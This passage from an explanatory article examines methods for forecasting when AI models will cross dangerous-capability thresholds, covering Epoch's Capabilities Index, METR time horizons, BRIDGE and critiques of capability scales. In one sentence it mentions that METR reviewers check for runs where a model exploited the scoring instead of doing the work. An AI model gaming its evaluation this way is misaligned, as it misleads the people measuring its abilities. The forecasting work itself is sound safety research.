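The scale has no natural zero or unit, so many sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. For example, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The choice of unit doesn't affect a crossing date, since it changes the remaining distance and the growth rate by the same factor.

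Whole-benchmark scores are much easier to find than answers to individual questions, so this approach can cover more tests and a longer period. But the results depend partly on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would roughly double its weight in the fit.

The single ability predicts scores fairly well where there is enough data. The average R² (the share of variation the model accounts for) is 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

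### The growth rate and the forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues next looked at frontier models, those with the highest ability of any model at the time of their release. Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so the method doesn't force ability to rise in a straight line. The roughly straight trend is therefore good evidence for extrapolating at a steady rate, at least over short periods.

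They then combined the abilities with estimates of training compute. With compute held fixed, ability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total yearly rise. Equivalently, developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. That sixfold figure rests on three families of Llama models, and the true factor could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50, so the estimate is of little use for forecasting.

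An ability of 2.65 means nothing by itself. To interpret it, Ho and colleagues compared their abilities with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take over it, at which the model succeeds half the time. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and kept the rest for checking:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

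The fit has an R² of 0.85. The R² was 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models. Combining the tests therefore seems to measure something that most single tests measure less well.

Extending the trend for three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a gain about three times the size of the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The corresponding time horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because time horizon grows exponentially with ability, so an error of 0.1 units in ability, about two months of progress, changes the time horizon by 45%. The three-year gain is 1.65 units in the paper's text but 1.8 in its chart, a difference that changes the time horizon by a factor of 1.7.

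Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Growth in compute could slow, or AI systems could speed up AI research.

### Detecting an acceleration

Forecasters can also use the same scale to detect changes in the pace of AI progress. When several benchmarks saturate in quick succession, models may be improving faster, or the benchmarks may just be similar in difficulty. Placing models and benchmarks on a common scale helps distinguish these explanations.

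Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to frontier ability and estimate the date at which they meet from the data. They count the change as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. They tested this method on simulated data, so that they knew the right answer. In a typical run, ability grew steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Each simulated model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, with some noise added.

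With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration hardly affected detection time.

A three-month delay in noticing faster growth can leave a developer with much less time than it expects. If the growth rate doubles when its forecast puts a pass mark 24 months away, three months later it will still expect to have 21 months left but will actually have nine.

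False alarms are a bigger problem. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real acceleration had a one-in-ten chance of occurring and the method never missed one, only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues reasonably recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in spring 2024, just below their cut-off.

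### How much depends on the choices

The paper's appendices repeat the analysis under different choices. The choice of benchmarks had little effect on the estimated growth rate. Over 100 refits, each with a random part of the benchmarks removed, the median rate was 0.54 units a year and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Fixing the scale with a benchmark other than WinoGrande barely changed the estimates. Lowering the minimum number of tests per model mostly added outliers.

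Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by training for particular tests. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it, and compared nine of these with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could be due to chance. However, the check is not very sensitive, because it uses few benchmarks and one reported score is weak evidence that anyone trained for a test.

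The starting year matters more. Including sparser data going back to 2019 lowers the growth estimate to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. At that rate, a gain of 1.8 units takes 4.3 years, compared with 3.3 years at 0.55. Reporting only the confidence interval around 0.55 would leave out this source of error.

The last check replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit, the two performed almost identically, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the line. This is reassuring for ranking models but a problem for forecasting when they will reach a high pass mark, because the two shapes agree in the middle and differ near the top.

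### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is a continually updated version of this method, and Epoch AI now calculates it from 41 benchmarks. Anthropic's in-house index uses the same method with internal benchmarks added, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) announced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new model keeps the same S-curve but finds a probability distribution over all the sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores, instead of the single best set that least squares finds.

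It also treats errors differently. Least squares counts a miss of five percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the scale, although scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. Epoch AI's methodology page describes the replacement, a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and s is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and just under 3 points at 98%. A surprising score near the top of a benchmark therefore counts for more than it used to, and scores on a noisy benchmark count for less.

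A Bayesian model also needs priors, which are assumptions about each quantity before any scores are considered. For abilities and difficulties, every value in a wide range is equally likely, so their priors have little influence. Slopes must be positive, and the model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes and noise levels usually vary. This pulls the estimates for a benchmark with few scores closer to the typical ones. That is useful for a new test, but its estimated slope then comes largely from other tests.

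The statistical model sets the scale by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of one. Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed. Every other AI model gets an average estimate and a 90% credible interval, which contains its ability with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The earlier version of the index got its intervals by refitting to 500 resampled versions of the data.

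The Bayesian fit produces thousands of sets of values, each with an ability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Analysts can count how many sets give one model a higher ability than another. A forecaster can also calculate a crossing date from each set and report the spread of dates. This spread accounts for any correlation between errors in slope and difficulty.

Very high scores are still a problem. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to this choice. Changing 100% to 99.99% instead would be about as defensible, and on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, 99.99% corresponds to an ability 11 points higher than 99.9% does. The effect on a model's final estimate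 is smaller because its other scores count too. But perfect scores are most common among the newest models, which have the most influence on a trend's direction.

Scores just short of perfect also give imprecise estimates of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index, in which a model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath has an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a model that scores 95% has an estimated ECI of 176 ± 4. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

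Epoch AI also cautions that old values can shift when new data come in, even for models whose own scores haven't changed. A forecaster should therefore take abilities, difficulties and the growth rate from the same release of the index.

### A worked crossing date

Epoch AI's methodology page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Neither evaluates dangerous capabilities, but the calculation would be the same for a benchmark that did.

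For a pass mark of 80%, the required ability is the difficulty plus ln(0.8/0.2)/α, and ln 4 is 1.386:

- WeirdML: 145.4 + 1.386/0.08 = 162.7
- ARC-AGI: 145.4 + 1.386/0.21 = 152.0

A model with an ability of 145.4 is expected to score 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. If the frontier starts there and rises by 15 points a year, it will take about 14 months to gain the 17.3 points needed to reach the threshold on WeirdML, but only about five months to gain the 6.6 points needed on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who knew only that the two tests were equally hard and that the best model scored 50% on each would have no reason to expect different dates.

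The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are illustrative.

| Change | WeirdML, months to 80% | ARC-AGI, months to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Slope 25% higher or lower | 11.1 to 18.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
| Difficulty 3 points lower or higher | 11.5 to 16.3 | 2.9 to 7.7 |
| Growth of 18 or 12 points a year | 11.6 to 17.3 | 4.4 to 6.6 |

If each of these is a 90% range and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly 9.5 to 20 months for WeirdML and 2.5 to 8.5 months for ARC-AGI. The slope contributes most to the WeirdML range, because a shallow curve takes a long time to climb from 50% to 80%, while the difficulty matters more on ARC-AGI. A steep test gives a developer a more precise date but less time to react, since going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 capability points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

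These figures assume an S-curve. If the true shape for WeirdML is a straight line with the same midpoint and the same slope there, the 80% crossing comes after 12 months instead of 14. For a pass mark of 95%, the line gives 18 months and the S-curve 29. Ho and colleagues could hardly distinguish the two shapes with their data, so the choice of shape alone makes the date for a 95% pass mark uncertain by nearly a year.

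The actual record gives similar dates. Epoch AI's frontier trend, which uses the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, before the Bayesian change, rises by 14 points a year. It passes 145.4 in April 2025, 152.0 in September 2025 and 162.7 in late June 2026. Its 90% prediction band, which shows where the next frontier model should fall, reaches 152.0 between July and December 2025 and 162.7 between March and September 2026. Those ranges are five and six months wide even though they treat slope and difficulty as exact and come from a line fitted to data from the same period.

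In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro became the first model to score above 152.0. We can't tell whether Claude Fable 5 reached 162.7 in June 2026, because its estimated score was 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. So even the date of a past crossing can be uncertain when the pass mark is expressed as an ability. By November 2026 a model had clearly passed 162.7, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the earlier trend.

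Both benchmarks in this example have plenty of scores in the middle of the range. For a threshold that is still some way off, a developer needs a new and very hard test, on which most scores are low. Suppose models with abilities of 140 and 145 score 5% and 8% on such a test. The curve through those two points has a difficulty of 169 and reaches 80% at an ability of 183. If the second model had scored two percentage points higher, at 10%, the difficulty would be 160 and the curve would reach 80% at an ability of 169, making the forecast crossing date 11 months earlier.

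These errors may also tend in one direction. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, this would make the forecast date too late and leave the developer less time to prepare than it expected. Better estimates require models with middling scores, but on a test like ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with capability, the 80% pass mark is less than 11 months away by the time a model scores 20%.

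## Forecasting from the time tasks take people

The ECI infers a test's difficulty from AI models' scores, which makes it least reliable for new and very hard tests. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled professionals. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

### The case for human time

The time a task takes people doesn't depend on which AI models attempt it, so researchers can measure it before any model can do the task. This helps most when a threshold is still far off.

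People who know no statistics can also understand a measure in hours, since they can picture a week of a software engineer's work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say the key idea of METR's work is to anchor ability to an outside scale in this way. They trace the idea to educational testing, where the Lexile Framework does something similar for reading.

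Thresholds for AI research are easy to express as task lengths. OpenAI's Tier 2 for self-improvement already refers to "complex, sustained tasks". METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and concluded that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. A developer could set a specific threshold, such as completing half of all month-long research projects attempted, and a forecaster would then need only the current time horizon and its growth rate to estimate when models will cross it.

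Length may also be what makes tasks hard for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 36% of 20-step tasks and 13% of 40-step tasks. The time a task takes people is a rough measure of how many steps it has, and METR found that this time strongly predicted whether models would succeed.

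### From human times to a doubling time

METR starts with a suite of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task typically gets about four attempts, and its human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the suite that METR used until late 2026, the attempts did not produce a usable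 time, so METR used an expert's estimate.

METR then tries out prompts and tools for the AI model on a small set of practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to human time in minutes, t:

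ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The slope is β, and α/β is the model's ability. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β).

The table shows a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
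| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of just over two hours and an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

A model can consistently succeed or consistently fail on individual tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

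A developer may want a threshold that requires higher reliability, but the 80% time horizon is read from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR explained in a January 2026 note on the metric's limitations that the curve's two parameters can't fit its top and bottom independently. A model that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% time horizon even though it has become no worse at short tasks.

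The last step is to plot the time horizons of frontier models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. If the time horizon doubles every d months and today's best model has a time horizon of h0, the crossing date for a required time horizon h* is

t* = t0 + d·log₂(h*/h0).

METR's estimate of the doubling time d has fallen twice. In March 2025 it was about seven months, for models released since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite and estimated 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. Part of this first drop comes from leaving out the slower early years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that a November 2026 update lowered the estimate to about 3.6 months.

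METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found four growth curves that fit the January 2026 data equally well.

Faisal also reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. The next table starts from 40 hours and shows how long it would take to reach two longer time horizons at each published doubling time.

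| Doubling time | Months to a work month (167 hours) | Months to a work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 | 20 |
| 4.3 months | 9 | 24 |
| 7 months | 14 | 40 |

The choice of success rate matters about as much as the choice of trend. If β is 0.6, a model needs a 50% time horizon of about five months to have an 80% chance of completing a month-long task. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the crossing date more than eight months later.

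### How the old suite ran out

The January 2026 revision of METR's task suite added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and most of the results fell within the confidence intervals from the old one. But in its February 2026 progress report, METR already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

The shortage was worst among the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 economics paper, found that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured on people, while the other 26 had estimates. Timing experts over several days is expensive, and many of them fail the tasks. The main advantage of human time is that it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how hard a task is, and this advantage was weakest for the tasks that separated the newest models.

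The confidence intervals widened accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and concedes that forecasts made that January were much too conservative. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

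The two ends of the interval for Mythos Preview are 2.7 doublings apart, which is nearly ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A forecaster who started from this model alone would have been uncertain about the crossing date by that much before making any assumption about the future.

Small analytical decisions also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR reported correcting a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress at the recent rate, but because the error affected recent models more, it also changed the slope of the trend.

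By June, METR could no longer put an upper limit on what the best models could do. It gave Mythos 5 only 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated before had failed. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, but would also have been consistent with one well above it. METR judged that Mythos 5 was not well above trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

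### The November 2026 update

METR published a replacement for its old task suite on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks related to AI research. The doubling time of about 3.6 months therefore comes from old and new tasks together. Exponential growth continued when the tasks changed, which is encouraging for forecasters, although the lengths of the new tasks are again largely estimates.

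The open-ended tasks address a long-standing weakness of the old suite, whose tasks were tidier than real work. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task in the old suite had 3.2 of these and that none had more than eight. METR had found earlier that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

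In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful, but it suggests that models are improving at work that requires judgement. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, however, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

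A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score, so developers can apply it most easily to tasks with answers that a computer can check. Training therefore works best on the same tasks that are easiest to put in a test. OpenAI reported a similar gap in November, with its models doing less well on real tasks that employees assigned them than on METR's original suite.

This makes a forecast of the AI research threshold from the 3.6-month trend more likely to be too early than too late. Choosing which experiment to run is part of an expert's work, and a model might finish a month of well-specified programming long before it can choose experiments well. A developer could still use the forecast date to begin preparing safeguards, since that is when models would become able to do a large part of the work.

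### Whether difficulty rises steadily with human time

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then increase difficulty as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂(t)), where f is a flexible curve that cannot fall and has the same shape for every AI model. If METR's assumption were right, the fitted f would be a straight line.

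They also fitted a fuller item response model. It gives each task its own difficulty, above or below the curve, and allows for similarity between tasks from the same family and between repeated runs of the same task. When an AI model attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. A statistical model that treated runs as independent predicted only about 60%. Six runs of one task therefore contain much less information than runs of six different tasks.

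The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model whose time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the statistical models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both new models beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

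The finding does little to weaken the evidence for METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They found that METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale, almost perfectly match the abilities from their own item response model (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of how ability has grown, even though its labels in minutes are misleading for part of its range.

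The danger is that the relation between task length and difficulty may not stay straight for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the old suite. If ability keeps rising at the rate that now doubles the time horizon every 3.6 months, models will go from 40 to 160 hours in about seven months with a straight relation. They will take 14 months if difficulty rises twice as steeply in that range, and could take only weeks if it hardly rises at all. Forecasters can't tell which of these is true by fitting the past trend more carefully.

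Human time is also a poor guide to AI success in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time correlates weakly with AI success in understanding video, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time weakly predictive across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Before using time horizons for biology, for example, a developer would need to check that the longer tasks in its evaluation are harder for models.

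### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats each human time as exact, though it may come from only a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves moved much more:

- Their confidence intervals widened by 14% once the analysis included uncertainty in the human times.
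- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. METR averages only successful attempts, which tends to leave out the people who would have needed longest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time depends only on the ratios between time horizons, so it doesn't change if every human task time is off by the same factor. If METR's professionals were all 2.3 times as fast as typical experts, every time horizon would be too short by that factor, and correcting the error would move the line on the logarithmic chart up without changing its slope.

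A crossing date is more sensitive to these errors. If the threshold is a month of a typical expert's work, an error of a factor of 2.3 in today's time horizon moves the date by 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the recent rate. Counting failed attempts would make the date one to two months earlier. If the developer sets the pass mark on the same timed tasks, these errors cancel out because the time horizon and the pass mark are wrong by the same factor, but it is still unclear what those tasks represent.

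METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR therefore thinks they probably take longer than someone who does equivalent work every day. A 40-hour time horizon may correspond to much less than a week of work for an engineer at an AI company who knows the code well.

One possible bias could change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models' time horizons would then be underestimated by a larger factor than those of early models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

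### Estimating human time from model results

METR's method needs a new human study for every new set of tasks. To avoid this, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard each task is from the successes and failures of AI models, then converts that difficulty into human time with a formula learned from tasks people have already done.

The study combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises). About half of the possible model-task pairs had results. The study fitted a two-parameter item response model to these results, with a difficulty b for each task.

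METR's tasks have both a difficulty and a human time, h, so they provide the conversion:

ln(h) = slope × b + intercept

The fit between task difficulty b and the time people took had an R² of 0.81, with each extra unit of difficulty multiplying that time by about 2.26. Substituting an AI model's ability θ for b in the fitted equation gives the model's time horizon.

Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on tasks they had not used to create it. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four broad ranges of human time, and the predicted times rose from each range to the next. The predictions matched the ranges better than two language models' estimates of how long a person would need, which were based on the task descriptions.

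On this scale, the time horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate. In the units of the earlier calculations, ability rose by about 1.7 a year. The agreement with METR's estimate is useful evidence that its trend does not depend on one set of tasks, but this evidence is not fully independent, because BRIDGE's data include METR's results and all of its human times come from METR.

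The two methods agree less well on the time horizons themselves. BRIDGE estimated a time horizon of about two hours for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If time horizons double every six months, that difference alone shifts the forecast date for crossing a threshold by about eight months.

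Time horizons have also grown faster than BRIDGE estimated. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in the autumn of 2026, whereas doubling every six months from METR's figure for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 would give 40 hours around the middle of 2027.

BRIDGE has other limits as a forecasting tool:

- It gives no reliable difficulty for a task that every model fails. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from Cybench, but they are the ones that matter most for a distant threshold. Timing people still works for them.
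- The conversion assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes.
- Its human times come only from software and AI research tasks. For a GDPval task in nursing or law, the converted figure is the length of a software task that is equally hard for AI, and a person might take much more or less time.
- GDPval has no automatic scoring, so an AI model judged the answers.

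This method is still an easy way to put a new test on a scale of hours once a few models can pass parts of it. A developer could use the method to get a first estimate, then time people on a sample of the tasks.

### Time horizons for cyberattack

Cybersecurity is the dangerous capability that suits this approach best, because capture-the-flag exercises have a clear end, a computer can check the answers, and competitions already record how long people took. In Cybench, these times range from under five minutes to more than 24 hours.

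Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE's predictions with those records. On the exercises that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded time. This is a good result for a formula learned from programming and research tasks, but the top of that range is four times the bottom. The predictions explained less than half of the variation between exercises (R² = 0.45).

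Cybench's first-solve times also differ from METR's times because they record how long the first successful competitors took, while METR averages over everyone who succeeded. The same exercise would therefore usually have a shorter time on Cybench's scale. If a developer set a pass mark of ten hours in first-solve time and used METR's trend to forecast when models would reach it, the forecast would be too early.

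A forecaster also can't assume that a model has the same time horizon for cyberattacks as for programming. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the cyber time horizon were a quarter as long as the general one and grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length two doublings later. That lag would be about seven months if time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and 14 months if they doubled every seven.

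OpenAI's Critical threshold, the most serious one for cyber, is harder to express in hours. It concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems, and researchers can't time people on finding a flaw that nobody knows exists. They could time experts on flaws found in the past, but the average would leave out the long searches that failed.

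## The case against dating a threshold crossing

Sceptics doubt that better statistics will make these forecasts reliable. Some object to the scales on which forecasters plot their trends, and others to the small, fragile tests used to set the pass marks. Many would rather test models often and leave a wide safety margin than predict when one will cross a threshold.

### Scales without equal steps

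On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. A scale with equal steps like this is an interval scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so nobody can tell from a chart whether AI is speeding up, slowing down or improving steadily.

The S-curve that Epoch AI assumes determines the size of the steps on the ECI. Under that curve, on a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability, and going from 73% to 88% takes another. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their scores about as well, and using it would change the size of the steps.

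Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are real units, but equal increases in minutes need not be equal increases in capability. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The next table shows an ability that rises by one unit a year and two rescalings of it that keep every model in the same order.

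| Year | Ability x | 2^x | √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 2.24 |

Progress looks steady on the first scale, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third, though the models are the same. If the pass mark requires an ability of 5 on the first scale, it requires 32 on the second and 2.24 on the third, so the crossing date is year 4 on all three.

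Dating a crossing therefore requires a stable mapping, in which a given value on the scale always corresponds to the same score on the dangerous-capability evaluation, but it doesn't require equal steps on the scale. Lewis accepts that extending a trend to a set value is "fine in itself", but points out that the forecast depends entirely on whether reaching that value means anything in the world.

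The choice of scale still affects how a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose that in year 3, three forecasters each draw a straight line through the two latest models, using different scales from the table. They predict years 4, 5 and 3.9 for a pass mark at ability 5, and years 7, 33 and 6.1 for a pass mark at ability 8. A sensible forecaster would pick the scale on which the past record is straightest, as METR did by plotting time horizons logarithmically. That works well enough for a nearby pass mark, but the record can't show that the trend will stay straight on that scale for years.

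A change in the scale itself would be a more serious problem for dating a crossing. Lewis observes that many of the tests added since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which newer models are especially strong. These later tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. This shift could have produced the acceleration in the ECI in 2024. METR's time horizons accelerated at about the same time, and Lewis suspects a similar cause, because METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply.

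Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the tests could have become steeper while the index still measured progress correctly. But if Lewis's interpretation is right, the recent ECI trend overstates progress in skills unlike those the tests measure, such as practical laboratory work, and forecast dates for those other skills will be too early.

### Whether there is an "AI IQ"

Some critics argue that there is no "AI IQ" whose rise would bring dangers in a predictable order. Many people imagine AI progress this way, expecting general intelligence to increase and the milder dangers to arrive first and serve as warnings.

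The critics' main evidence is that machines have gained abilities in an order few people expected. Computers beat the world chess champion decades before they could hold a conversation, and chatbots wrote fluent essays while still struggling to count the letters in a word. Researchers often discovered what a larger language model could do only after training it. Developers also keep adding tools, specialised training and supporting software, so the system people use has no fixed level of ability. If the critics are right, a developer can't use a high general score to decide whether to prepare for the biology threshold or the cyber one.

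This argument is a reason not to infer dangers directly from a general score, but it doesn't show that general scores are useless. Ruan and colleagues found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The chess example also compares very different kinds of machine. Lewis thinks a single axis works fairly well among language models because they resemble one another, and that the axis is more trustworthy than its units. A forecaster can also estimate a separate difficulty for each test of a dangerous capability, without assuming that those capabilities will appear in any particular order.

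A strong common factor would make early warnings less reliable. If dangerous abilities rise together, a single new model could gain several at once, and developers might never see a mild danger on its own first.

### What twenty tasks can show

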